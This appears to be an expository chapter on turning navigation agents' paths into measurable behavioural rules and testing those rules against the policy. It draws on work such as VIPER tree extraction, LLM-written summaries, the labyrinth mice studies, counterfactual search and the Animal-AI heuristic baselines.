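The original three lines predict the next stretch of path reasonably well when an agent is crossing the middle of an ordinary room. They are less accurate at corridor exits, in corners and in room 24, where the known exceptions occur, and they are not a reliable way to predict whether a particular run will reach the vest.

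## How are paths turned into rules that can be measured?

Bayer and colleagues read their rule off the plotted paths by eye, so two people could look at the same plot and disagree about where an arc ends and wall-following begins. Measuring the path still requires this judgement, but makes it explicit as a few numbers that someone else can check or change.

### From poses to labels

The measurement starts from the agent's pose at every step. *Curvature* is the change of heading divided by the distance travelled, so it is zero on a straight line and large on a tight bend. The distance to the nearest wall comes from the floor plan. A *turning event* is a large change of heading over little or no distance. It needs its own definition because curvature is undefined when the agent turns on the spot and the distance travelled is zero.

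Here is a made-up path in a room 200 units wide and 100 deep. The agent starts 43 units from the top wall with a heading of 86 degrees. A heading of 90 degrees points straight at that wall, and 0 degrees runs along it to the right. In each step the agent turns by the amount shown (right-hand turns are negative) and then moves forward.

| Step | Turn (degrees) | New heading | Distance moved | Curvature (degrees per unit) | Wall distance afterwards | Label |
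|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 80 | 10 | −0.6 | 33.2 | arc |
| 2 | −6 | 74 | 10 | −0.6 | 23.5 | arc |
| 3 | −6 | 68 | 10 | −0.6 | 14.3 | arc |
| 4 | −6 | 62 | 10 | −0.6 | 5.4 | arc |
| 5 | −62 | 0 | 0 | none | 5.4 | turn |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5.4 | follow |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5.4 | follow |
| 8 | −6 | −6 | 10 | −0.6 | 6.5 | follow |
| 9 | −6 | −12 | 10 | −0.6 | 8.6 | follow |
| 10 | −6 | −18 | 10 | −0.6 | 11.7 | arc |
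| 11 | −6 | −24 | 10 | −0.6 | 15.7 | arc |

The labels come from three definitions:

- A step is a "turn" if the heading changes by more than 30 degrees while the agent moves less than 5 units.
- It is "follow" if the agent moves and the wall is within 10 units at both the start and the end of the step.
- It is "arc" if neither of these applies and the curvature is between 0.2 and 2 degrees per unit in either direction.

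Joining neighbouring steps with the same label gives four segments: an arc of 40 units, a turn, 40 units of wall-following and another arc. The arcs have a radius of about 95 units.

The wall-following segment depends heavily on the 10-unit threshold. In steps 8 and 9, the agent is already bending away from the wall with the same curvature as in its arcs. These steps are labelled "follow" only because the wall is still close. With a threshold of 6 units, both steps become "arc" and the wall-following segment shrinks to 20 units. With a threshold of 20 units, the second arc becomes "follow", and so does step 4, although the agent is heading steeply towards the wall. The labels in the table stay the same only for thresholds between about 8.6 and 11.7 units.

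The labels also depend on segment length. Suppose the observer measures curvature over blocks of four steps. Steps 5 to 8 then contain 68 degrees of turning over 30 units, or about 2.3 degrees per unit. The path is then labelled as a wide arc, a tight bend and another wide arc, with no wall-following. The same problem arose with the labyrinth agent, and Bayer and colleagues dealt with it by moving the agent to a larger room. The observer can also check the rule without new runs by repeating the labelling with several thresholds and block lengths and keeping only the parts that hold each time.

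### Relating the labels to what the agent sensed

A list of segments describes the path, but a behavioural rule also has to specify when each kind of movement occurs. To find this out, the observer looks at what the agent could sense just before each label changes.

In the example, the agent turns when the wall is 5.4 units away. The rule "turn when a wall is within 6 units" fits the path until steps 6 and 7, where the agent goes straight on with the wall just as close but now beside it. "Turn when a wall is within 10 units straight ahead" fits every step, but the observer could find this rule only after measuring the distance ahead as well as the distance to the nearest wall.

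With many paths, the observer should count both how many turns began near a wall and how often the agent turned when it came near one. Suppose 95 of 100 turns began near a wall, but the agent came that near to a wall 400 times in total. It turned on fewer than a quarter of those occasions, so the rule "turn when near a wall" is missing a condition.

Wall distance is also the observer's measurement. The labyrinth agent received only pixel values, so "a wall is within 10 units ahead" can only stand in for some change in the image. This substitution may work well in rooms with familiar textures and fail elsewhere, as it did in room 24.

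### Three kinds of path from the same small networks

Step-by-step labels suit one agent in one place, but statistics taken over all of an agent's runs are more practical for comparing many agents. *Visuospatial Navigation Without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps* (Govoni and Romanczuk, 2025) uses two such statistics, each calculated from tens of thousands of simulated paths per agent, to sort agents into recognisable kinds of behaviour.

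The agents search a square arena of 1,000 by 1,000 units for a circular patch that they cannot see. They can tell the four walls apart and see them through a few rays spread over a 144-degree field of view. In the basic version, each ray identifies only the wall it hits. A neural network with fewer than 300 parameters converts this input into a turn of up to 90 degrees left or right, and the agent moves more slowly when it turns more sharply. The network has no memory, so the policy is reactive. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the parameters over 1,000 generations, favouring networks that reached the patch quickly from random starting positions and headings.

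Govoni and Romanczuk found three classes of behaviour:

- *Indirect sequential* agents travel in straight segments joined by sharp turns, often starting in a direction that does not lead to the patch.
- *Biased diffusive* agents loop and spin, but drift towards the patch overall.
- *Direct pathing* agents go almost straight to it. They appeared only when the rays also carried information about distance.

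*Decorrelation time* measures how long an agent keeps its heading. With φ for the heading and t₀ for the starting time of the measurement, Govoni and Romanczuk average over runs:

C(t) = average of cos[φ(t₀ + t) − φ(t₀)]

C starts at 1, and the decorrelation time is the number of steps until C falls below one half. Since the cosine of 60 degrees is one half, an agent that turned steadily by 1 degree per step would have a decorrelation time of 60 steps. Looping agents therefore have short decorrelation times. Indirect sequential agents have longer ones because they hold a heading until their next sharp turn.

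*Directedness* measures how predictable the heading is at a given place. Govoni and Romanczuk divide the arena into small areas and the possible headings into 16 directions. For each area they calculate the entropy H, a measure of how evenly the headings are spread, from the share p of steps with each heading:

H = −Σ p log p

directedness = (Hmax − H) / (Hmax − Hmin)

Directedness is 1 if every path through an area has the same heading and 0 if all 16 headings are equally common. Two equally common headings give 0.75, and four give 0.5. An agent's score is the average over the areas.

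| Class | Decorrelation time (steps) | Directedness |
|---|---|---|
| Biased diffusive | below 90 | below 0.6 |
| Indirect sequential | 105 to 140 | above 0.65 |
| Direct pathing | above 155 | above 0.65 |

A directedness of 0.6 corresponds to about three equally common headings, so the biased diffusive agents typically pass through the same place in more than three directions.

The measurement leaves out the first 25 steps of every run, while the agent is orienting itself. This is essential because the agents start with headings in all directions, so even a perfect direct pathing agent must first turn to face the patch. If the measurement began at step 0, the average cosine would fall to about zero as soon as the agents had turned, and the straightest paths would have a short decorrelation time. Govoni and Romanczuk also exclude areas near the walls, where they have less data, and areas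 near the patch, because the agents keep moving after they reach it.

Some agents are hybrids that fall in the gaps between classes. Govoni and Romanczuk classified these by looking at their paths and all the plots together, which they describe as subjective, and they relabelled a few agents that the cut-offs had already placed. With the distance signal at half strength, the paths form a continuum from indirect sequential through direct pathing to biased diffusive. Two automatic clustering methods produced similar boundaries, so the classes don't depend only on the chosen cut-offs. However, an individual agent's label means little if the agent is near a boundary.

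Indirect sequential agents evolve more often when agents have few visual rays, and biased diffusive agents when they have more. The indirect sequential agents performed best with 8 rays and the biased diffusive agents with 16, and their best results were similar. Noise in the viewing angle disrupted the indirect sequential agents but had little effect on the biased diffusive ones. With the full distance signal, performance approached that of perfectly straight paths. As Govoni and Romanczuk weakened the signal, direct pathing became rarer and then disappeared abruptly.

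The indirect sequential agents make their sharp turns along curved lines across the arena. These lines match the places where two rays hit two neighbouring corners at the same moment. Changing the field of view, moving a corner or changing the agent's speed altered the lines. This supports a rule based on what the agent senses, in which it goes straight until two corners line up with two rays and then turns. The rule predicts where the next turn will be, which a label such as "indirect" does not.

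The name given to a path can also imply an explanation for it. Researchers who study rats in a water maze have described similar indirect paths as "indirect search", and looping approaches as "self-orienting" or even "nonsense movements". Govoni and Romanczuk suggest that both could be parts of a working strategy. Their simulated networks can produce such paths while reliably reaching the goal, but this doesn't show that rats use the same policy.

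The two classes without distance information evolved in the same arena, with the same kind of network and senses. A single champion, like the one in the labyrinth study, is therefore weak evidence of how other agents from the same training would behave.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Automatic methods can produce a rule without a person labelling the path. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 17 works that copy a policy into a decision tree, five that copy one into a program, and two that use sets of rules.

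A *decision tree* is a series of questions about measured features, ending in an action. "Is a wall within 10 units ahead? If so, turn right; if not, go forward" is a tree with three nodes, one for the question and one for each action. The best-known method for copying a policy into a tree is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced. It works as follows:

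1. Run the trained policy and record each state with the action the policy chose.
2. Train a tree to predict those actions.
3. Run the tree, and record what the original policy would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new tree, and repeat.
5. Keep the tree that performs best.

Step 3 matters because an imperfect tree soon reaches states that the original policy never visited, and its training data must include examples of how to recover. VIPER took this procedure from an earlier method, DAgger, and added a weighting that favours training examples from states where a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward. The weight of a state is the expected future reward under the original policy minus the expected reward after the worst available action.

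For example, suppose an agent in an open room expects a reward of 0.80 if it goes forward and 0.79 if it turns. The weight is the difference, 0.01. At a doorway, going forward still has an expected reward of 0.80, but a wrong turn leads to a long detour and lowers it to 0.30. The weight there is 0.50, so relative to the open room, the doorway appears in the training data 50 times as often as it would without weighting.

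Bastani and colleagues justify this with an artificial task in which the best policy moves left along a row of states and then takes a side exit. The rule "always go left" matches that policy at every step but one, but it misses the exit and earns nothing. The rule "always go right" differs from the policy at almost every step, yet it reaches another exit with nearly the full reward. A tree trained to match as many actions as possible can therefore miss the ones that earn the reward.

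In a version of the video game Pong, VIPER's tree matched the original network's score of 21, the maximum, with 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. A tree of 769 nodes is still far too long to read as a behavioural rule, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance. For a simulated running robot, VIPER produced 9,757 nodes and scored about 4% below the network, but three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that when a tree approximates the original policy poorly, it also performs poorly.

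A small tree with a perfect score can still misdescribe the policy. In a simplified Pong game, a 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test runs. Bastani and colleagues then used a program to check every possible starting state in a given range, and found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not fail in that case.

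The features limit what a tree can express. Bastani and colleagues gave the Pong trees positions and velocities rather than the pixels the network received. In the made-up room, a tree could use the distance to the wall ahead or coordinates, as in "If you are more than 90 units up the room and your heading is above 30 degrees, turn right." Both rules reproduce the agent's turning over all 11 steps, but if someone moved the top wall, only the rule about the wall ahead would still make sense. A tree that receives only the current view cannot reproduce an agent that alternates its turns from memory, unless the previous turn is also a feature.

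### Fitting programs and logical rules to runs

A program can be more compact than a tree because it can reuse its parts. In *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023) searched for short programs that reproduce a maze agent's actions. The agent sees a five-by-five patch of grid cells. The programs can look up a cell, compare it with an object such as a wall, check which way the agent faces and choose an action. One of their simplest examples turns left if a particular cell contains a wall and otherwise goes forward, which is close to a Braitenberg-style rule.

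The search starts with three-step segments and moves on to longer ones once it can reproduce at least 10% of the segments. A segment counts as reproduced only if some program matches every action in it. The methods reproduced segments of up to about 50 steps, while complete runs lasted up to 1,000 steps. In the maze, methods based on systematic search reproduced segments almost twice as long as language-model methods did.

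Eberhardinger and colleagues warn that the explanations can be incorrect because each program covers only part of a run, and they consider programs for longer segments more reliable. For example, the agent goes forward in both steps 6 and 7 of the made-up path, so "always go forward" and "go forward if there is a wall on the left" both reproduce that segment perfectly. Only a longer segment can distinguish the two rules. The score also allows a different program for each segment, so a high score could come from many unrelated programs.

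A program can match a long stretch of a path and still contain irrelevant conditions. One program that reproduced 24 consecutive steps begins by checking whether the agent is facing a particular direction. In the three steps that the study illustrates, the agent never faces that way and the check makes no difference. A reader could easily mistake the check for part of the agent's strategy.

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, extracted if-then rules instead. *Inductive logic programming* searches for the shortest set of logical rules that fits recorded examples, using only conditions supplied by a person. In one of their tasks, two agents carry shelves through a simulated warehouse. Under one extracted rule, an agent goes forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the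 north. Under another, it goes forward if it is carrying an unwanted shelf and the other agent is anywhere in view to the west. The second rule has no obvious purpose and may reflect a coincidence in the recorded runs.

Veronese and colleagues measure the match with an *activation rate*. For a given action, it is

(times the agent took the action and the rules also permitted it) / (times the agent took the action)

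For the full set of rules in the warehouse, this rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The rules captured loading a shelf best and movement worst, which is discouraging for explaining navigation. The rate also fell in larger warehouses, though the loading rules still worked fairly well.

The rate is an imperfect measure of accuracy because it does not penalise a rule for permitting an action the agent did not take. For example, the rule "always permit going forward" would score 100% for going forward. The learning procedure, unlike the rate, takes the other actions into account.

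Veronese and colleagues say the results for movement were poor because an agent can replace one movement with others, such as a right turn with three left turns. In a second task, where "left" and "right" moved the agent directly instead of turning it, the activation rates for movement were much higher. The supplied conditions may also have contributed. They covered what the agent was carrying and the positions of deliverable shelves, goals and the other agent, but not ordinary shelves or the edge of the grid, so no rule could include those obstacles. When the researchers scrambled the values in the conditions, the match fell most for the agent's load and the deliverable shelves, and least for the other agent. This test shows which of the supplied conditions the rules depend on, but it cannot identify relevant conditions that were left out.

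### Having a language model write the summary

A language model can produce a readable rule directly, without being limited to a fixed list of conditions. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted 50 runs of each agent into text describing what the agent saw and did at every step, then asked GPT-4 Turbo to summarise the behaviour. They generated ten summaries for each agent and chose one that was neither the most general nor the most specific.

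One agent had to find a key and unlock a door while seeing only a three-by-three patch of cells. The language model summarised its behaviour as a "right-wall method", in which the agent moves forward until it meets an obstacle and then turns. Bayer and colleagues reached the same kind of rule by eye.

Admoni and colleagues checked the summaries by asking six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning to watch videos of about two minutes and write their own. Three students assessed each agent. Averaged over six agents, the language model's summaries covered 81.4% of the points the students made (recall), and the students accepted 81.9% of the points in those summaries (precision). Partial matches counted as half. These figures measure agreement between observers. The students had no access to the policies' inner workings, so they could have shared the language model's mistakes.

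Every student rejected the language model's claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". A path can show that an agent avoids walls, but checking for them would be part of the mechanism inside the agent, and the language model had no record of that.

Readers can make the same mistake. In a study with 192 participants, 75.5% found the written summary better than a video summary for understanding the agent. One participant thought it revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", although the language model had never seen code. When participants then matched summaries to videos of agents, those with written summaries were not significantly more accurate than those with video summaries, but they were significantly more confident for the short-sighted agent.

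GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, and newer models would probably describe the runs more accurately. But they would still depend on how the runs are converted into text. If the text mentions nearby objects but omits the agent's distance from the wall or its previous turns, the language model has little basis for inferring a rule that depends on the omitted information.

Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, use summaries of runs for a different purpose, to improve the agent. Their agent is a language model. After a batch of runs, a language model extracts useful skills and *mistake records*, which each give a recurring failure, its likely cause and a correction. The agent receives these as instructions in later runs. In maze tasks, the share of mazes it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 60.7% to 64.9% with a larger model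 and from 47.9% to 56.4% with a smaller one. For the larger model, the gain was about as large as the variation between repeated experiments, and a different method that retrieves useful memories of earlier runs reached 66.7%.

A better success rate shows that the skills and mistake records together were useful, but not that each record identified the right cause. A record such as "You turned back too early because you forgot the last junction; mark each junction you pass" could help an agent even if it had turned back for some other reason. Testing the stated cause would require changing only that cause and seeing whether the agent still turned back too early.

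## How can a rule be tested against the policy?

A behavioural rule can match a policy at four levels. It can choose the same action as the policy at each step of the policy's recorded runs, and it can do so in the situations that arise when the rule controls the agent. It can also take the agent to the same places, and succeed and fail in the same runs. A rule may match well at one level and badly at another, so each level needs its own measurement.

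### Agreement on single actions

The easiest level to measure needs no new runs. The observer works out what the rule would do at each step of the policy's recorded runs and counts the matches:

action agreement = (steps where the rule and the policy give the same action) / (all steps)

This score looks impressive whenever one action dominates. If an agent goes forward 85% of the time, the rule "always forward" scores 0.85, although it would run into the first wall and stay there. A more careful rule that scores 0.94 has gained 0.09 out of a possible 0.15, so it closes only 60% of the gap:

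share of gap closed = (rule's score − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score)

Over 1,000 steps, this agent turns 150 times and the better rule makes 60 mistakes. If every mistake is a missed turn, the rule misses 40% of the turns, which are what a navigation rule is supposed to explain. Agreement is therefore worth reporting separately for each action.

Small error rates also add up over a run. If a rule matches the policy on 98% of steps and its errors are independent, a 200-step run contains four mismatches on average, and the chance of having none is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. Real errors probably cluster in difficult places such as corners, which would leave more runs free of errors but put several mistakes in the same spot. The effect of a mismatch also depends on where it happens, as with the doorway in the VIPER example.

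### Letting the rule steer

Testing a rule on a recorded run doesn't show the consequences of its mistakes, because each step starts from the policy's recorded position, whatever the rule chose before. When the rule steers the agent, each step starts from where the rule's previous choices led, including any mistakes.

*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) gives a simple model of this problem, in which each error raises the chance of another by a fixed amount until the robot is wrong at every step. If the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 2 percentage points with each error, it reaches 100% after 49 errors, which takes about 224 steps on average. At a constant 2%, the same number of steps would contain four or five errors. The model is pessimistic for navigation because its error rate never falls. In the "My Way Home" labyrinth, the walls kept realigning the agent, so a rule that uses the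 walls in the same way might recover from small mistakes.

Research on self-driving cars confirms that agreement on recorded data can be a poor guide to driving performance. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Better-chosen test data and error measures made the recorded scores more informative. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found an even weaker relationship between recorded scores and driving performance than earlier studies had. A measure that accounts for the model's uncertainty improved the correlation by over 13%, but it still only estimates what would happen on the road.

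For a simulated agent, there is little reason to rely on an estimate. The second level of fidelity has a direct test:

1. Start the rule from a range of poses and let it choose every action.
2. At each step, give the policy the same observation and record what it would have done.
3. Calculate the share of steps on which the two agree.

VIPER collects its training data in the same way. If the policy has memory, it must receive all the observations from the rule's run in order, because its action at step 50 may depend on an observation from step 10. The score also covers only the places the rule reaches. A rule that never leaves the first room could match the policy at every step there and still be useless for the rest of the labyrinth.

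### Comparing where they go

To compare paths, the observer can divide the floor into cells and calculate the share of time that the policy (p) and the rule (q) spend in each one. Their overlap is

overlap = Σ min(p, q)

which is 1 if they divide their time identically and 0 if they never enter the same cell. For example, suppose the policy spends 90% of its time along the edges of a room and 10% in the middle, while the rule spends 50% in each. With the room divided into just these two areas, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A cruder measure that only checks whether both visited each area would give a perfect score.

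*Of Mice and Machines* (2025) used a cruder measure of this kind to compare trained agents with real mice. One agent's visits overlapped with the mice's by 20.9%, and a modified version's by 86.1%. Yet the modified agent lacked the mice's extreme wall-following, which kept them close to the wall for an entire trial. A measure of coverage can therefore miss the habit that a Braitenberg-style rule describes.

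*Feature-Based Navigation Strategy Selection in Complex Maze Environments* instead scored candidate rules by correlating their visits to each place with people's visits. It compared rules based on exits, angle to the target and distance to the target in 25 grid mazes with several starting places. The angle rules matched people better than the exit rules in most of the mazes, but not all, and combining rules added little. The study found only weak signs that a maze's features could predict whether the angle or exit rules would fit better, and its set of mazes was small and unbalanced. The best-fitting rule may therefore differ between mazes, and it isn't yet clear how to predict which one it will be.

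Visit counts also discard the order of the visits. An agent that circles a room clockwise can have the same counts as one that circles it anticlockwise, so visit counts can't reliably test a rule about clockwise arcs. Counting moves from one cell to the next distinguishes the two. It also helps to compare one half of the policy's runs with the other half. If the halves overlap by only 0.9, a rule that scores 0.88 against the policy is about as good as the data can show.

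### Matching the failures

The fourth level compares outcomes from the same starting poses:

outcome agreement = (starts from which both succeed or both fail) / (all starts)

A rule can have the same success rate as the policy and still fail in different runs. Suppose the policy and the rule each reach the goal in 70 of 100 runs, but for unrelated reasons. They will both succeed in about 49 runs and both fail in about 9, an outcome agreement of about 58%. The rule reproduces only about 9 of the policy's 30 failures, so it would be little help to an engineer who wants to know when the policy fails.

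A faithful rule has to reproduce the policy's weaknesses. The labyrinth agent failed in more than half of its runs from room 24 and from corridor 25. If a coded version of its rule reliably reached the vest from both places, it would describe the agent less accurately because it navigated better. The type of failure matters too, since circling a pillar and running out of time on a long detour have different causes.

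### Scoring rules that give probabilities

Some policies choose at random among several actions, and some rules only describe what an agent usually does. Counting matches wastes information in these cases, because a rule that gives the correct action a probability of 0.9 gets no more credit than one that gives it 0.4 and the alternatives less. *Cross-entropy* uses the probabilities themselves. For N steps, it is

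cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(action taken)

The score is in bits per action, and lower is better. With three possible actions, a rule that gives each a probability of one third scores log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. A rule that gives the action the policy chose a probability of 0.7 scores 0.51 bits for that step. If it gives that action a probability of 0.1, it scores 3.32 bits, and if it rules the action out, the score is infinite.

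The observer should fit the probabilities on some runs and score them on held-out runs. Otherwise a rule with enough special conditions could score well by reproducing the recorded path.

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, applied this method to 19 mice. For seven hours, each mouse could freely enter and leave a dark maze with 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could get water at one dead end.

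Rosenberg and colleagues found four turning biases in the mice's exploration and measured each as a probability. At a junction, a mouse that arrived from the stem of the T usually went on instead of turning back, and tended to turn the opposite way from its previous turn. A mouse that arrived along the bar also usually went on, with a mild preference for turning into the stem over continuing straight. Together, these biases form a rule that requires memory of only the last move and does not depend on where the mouse is.

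They compared this rule with *Markov chains*, which here are tables of how likely each action is after each sequence of recent places. Longer sequences hold more information but soon become too rare to learn from. There are 63 × 3ᵏ⁻¹ possible sequences of k places ending at a junction, which gives 189 for two places but 15,309 for six, almost as many as the 16,192 steps that the median mouse took in a night. Tables with a fixed sequence length began to fail on held-out data when the sequences were longer than two places. The best model used sequences of varying length, about four places on average, and kept a long sequence only if it occurred often enough.

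Rosenberg and colleagues fitted each model to 80% of a mouse's path and tested its predictions on the remaining 20%, repeating this for five different splits. They added one to every count in the Markov tables to avoid infinite scores. For example, if a sequence had been seen seven times and an action had never followed it, that action received a probability of 1/10 instead of zero.

| Model | Cross-entropy (bits per choice) | Search efficiency relative to the mice | Variation in visits to dead ends explained |
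|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 1.585 | 60% | not given |
| Four biases | about 1.46 | 87% | 51% |
| Variable-length Markov chain | 1.24 | no closer than the biases | 66% |

The second column follows from the report that the biases scored about 18% worse than the Markov chains. Search efficiency depends on how many visits to dead ends the mouse makes before it has seen half of the dead ends. A perfect searcher needs 32 visits, while one typical mouse needed 76.

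The four biases achieve only about a third of the Markov chain's improvement over random choices in predicting individual turns. But they close about two-thirds of the gap in search efficiency between random choices and the mice, and the more elaborate model does no better. The biases therefore describe well how the mice search efficiently, but predict the next turn poorly. They describe only exploration, because Rosenberg and colleagues excluded direct runs to the water and the exit from this comparison. The remaining 1.24 bits may be true randomness, or may depend on something none of the models included.

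*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents a newer model of the same mice, in which a mouse switches between three goals. Sheng and colleagues interpret these as finding water, going home and exploring. A small network with memory estimates which goal is active. The model's held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier model of the same type (closer to zero is better). These figures aren't comparable with the 1.24 bits, because Sheng and colleagues scored whole stretches of path, including the predictable runs to the water. Their network also receives the mouse's current action as an input, so if the test score uses the network's estimate for that same step, the model already has some information about the action it is supposed to predict.

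Sheng and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated agent whose rule was known: it became more likely to abandon its goal each time it met a barrier. The method closely recovered the agent's goal switches. This is a sensible check for any automatic way of finding rules, because nobody knows the right answer for a real policy in advance.

### Changing something and predicting the result

Two rules can fit every recorded run but explain the agent's turns differently. Suppose an agent always turns at height 94, 6 below the top wall at height 100. If the observer moves the wall to height 120, a rule based on distance to the wall ahead predicts a turn at 114, and a rule based on coordinates predicts one at 94. A turn at 104 would count against both. The observer should write down the predictions and the acceptable error before running the test, because it is easy to adjust the rule afterwards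 and count the result as a success.

The same approach could help with the labyrinth agent's curves at corridor exits. Mirroring the room from left to right should reverse the agent's path if it always curves away from the nearer wall, but the path should still bend to the right if the agent always makes a clockwise arc. Bayer and colleagues already intervened when they released the agent in an empty room, though they did so mainly to find their rule.

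Researchers often propose explanations without testing them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed papers that used *saliency maps* to explain the behaviour of game-playing agents. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Of the 46 claims they found in 11 papers, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be difficult to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

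Atrey and colleagues recommend that each claim name the relevant objects, what the agent has learned about them and the behaviour that results. They applied this to *Breakout*, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Saliency maps highlight the gap, or "tunnel", that forms in the bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks are moved sideways, but Atrey and colleagues found that it did not. Because they measured the highlighting rather than where the agent sent the ball, the result weakens the evidence that the agent aims at the tunnel but does not disprove it.

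In *Amidar*, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the score on the screen. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score and nothing else in the game. The agent then earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the type of change, while the highlighting stayed almost the same. The agent evidently relied on a number that a human player could ignore. A navigation policy could also depend on a wall colour that is not part of its rule, and only changing the colour would reveal this.

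Interventions can also mislead. If we cover the left side of an agent's image to test whether a wall there makes it turn, the agent might react to the cover itself, because the covered image may be unlike anything in training. Covering an equal area on the right is a useful comparison. Atrey and colleagues call covering part of an image a *distortion*, because it alters the pixels and not the world behind them. They prefer to change the world and let the simulator draw the new image. Even then, an intervention can change more than the feature being tested, which they call a *fat-hand* intervention. For example, moving an agent to a new place to test its response to a pillar also changes its distance from every wall. They also warn that repeated interventions are less suitable for agents with memory, which may carry the effects of one change into the next.

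Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether their mice returned to the water by following a scent trail they had left, which would require no memory of the route. The maze was symmetrical, so turning it by 180 degrees would make any such trail lead to the dead end opposite the water. The researchers turned the whole maze for two experienced mice and only the floor for two others. Three of the four went to the water on their first entry without visiting the opposite dead end, and the fourth visited it once before finding the water. After the change, however, the mice visited the opposite dead end 1.8 times as often as before, and their reward rate fell to about 70% of its earlier level. Cues in the maze may therefore have helped, but the mice could find the water without them.

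### Finding the smallest change that alters an action

An observer has to decide which changes to try, and may not think of the one that matters. For agents in small, discrete worlds, a computer can try them systematically. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, describe each state by a few features and define the distance between two states as

distance = (sum of the differences in numerical features) + (number of other features that differ)

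Starting from one state, their program checks the policy's action in every state at distance 1, then moves outwards through states where the action stays the same. The connected set of states with the same action is the *robustness region*. The nearest states with a different action are the *minimal counterfactuals*.

Suppose an agent is four cells from a wall on a red floor and goes forward. The program first makes one change to this situation (distance 1), placing the agent three cells from the wall, five cells from the wall, or four cells from the wall on a blue floor. The agent goes forward each time. With two changes (distance 2), the agent turns when it is two cells from the wall on red and when it is three cells from the wall on blue. The rule "turn when the wall is two cells away" predicts the first turn but not the second. The agent went forward at three cells on red, so floor colour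 also affects whether it turns.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on a simulated taxi that collects and delivers a passenger. When the trained taxi was at the passenger's location, the region for its "pick up" action contained three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one cell or placing the passenger elsewhere changed the action. This supports the rule "pick up the passenger when you are in the same place, wherever they want to go". In another state, the taxi's decision to drive south had a region of 125 states. Elashkin and Grumberg interpret this large region as a sign of mastery, but size alone is not enough evidence, since a taxi that always drove south would have the largest possible region.

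They also examined an agent that has to reach a goal in a small grid room. Its decision to go forward had a region of 16 states in one state but only two in another, where turning the agent or moving it one cell usually changed its action. They describe the second decision as brittle. However, an equally narrow region was appropriate for the taxi's decision to pick up a passenger, so the observer has to look at which changes alter the action as well as how many do.

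The method gives exact results only for a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state, and only for the features the user supplies. If the agent has memory, those features would have to include its contents. The search can also become very large, so Elashkin and Grumberg provide a version that stops once it has found the nearest changes. Some of the states the method checks may never occur in a real run, so an exception to the rule in one of those states may have no practical effect.

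### Would a hand-coded rule pass the same test?

A hand-coded agent with a few simple rules provides a *null hypothesis*, the explanation to reject before accepting a more elaborate one. If this agent also succeeds at a task, the policy's success is not evidence that it uses anything more elaborate, such as a map or a plan, even if the task looks difficult.

The Animal-AI environment, a simulated arena for tests based on animal experiments, comes with agents for this purpose. Ecosyste.ms' *Animal-AI 3*, a copy of the documentation for an older version, lists a tutorial on "a hand-coded Braitenberg Vehicle baseline". In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) describe a newer one, which they call the heuristic agent. It detects objects with 45 rays spread over the 60 degrees in front of it. In a foraging task, it follows two rules:

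- Move towards food.
- If you are stuck, move forward while turning left or right, chosen at random, until you speed up again.

Voudouris and colleagues compared the heuristic agent over 100 runs with two trained neural networks, PPO and Dreamer-v3. Dreamer-v3, the larger of the two, has 200 million parameters and learns a model of its surroundings. Its foraging scores did not differ significantly from the heuristic agent's, and PPO did worse than both. A high score on this task is therefore not evidence that Dreamer-v3 used its learned model to plan a route.

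They also ran the agents on 900 tasks from a 2019 competition. Out of 64 places, Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th, a heuristic agent 27th, a random agent 60th and PPO 61st. Compared with the random agent, the odds of passing a task (the ratio of passes to failures) were about six times as high for both Dreamer-v3 and the heuristic agent, about 22 times as high for the competition's two best entries, and about 47 times as high for children aged six to ten. Beating a random agent is therefore a much weaker result than beating an agent that follows a few sensible rules.

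One group of these tasks is called "Internal Modelling" because the lights go out for part of the run, so the agent would seem to need an internal record of what it saw. The heuristic agent performed competitively on this group. Some of these tasks may be solvable by continuing in the same direction until the lights come back on.

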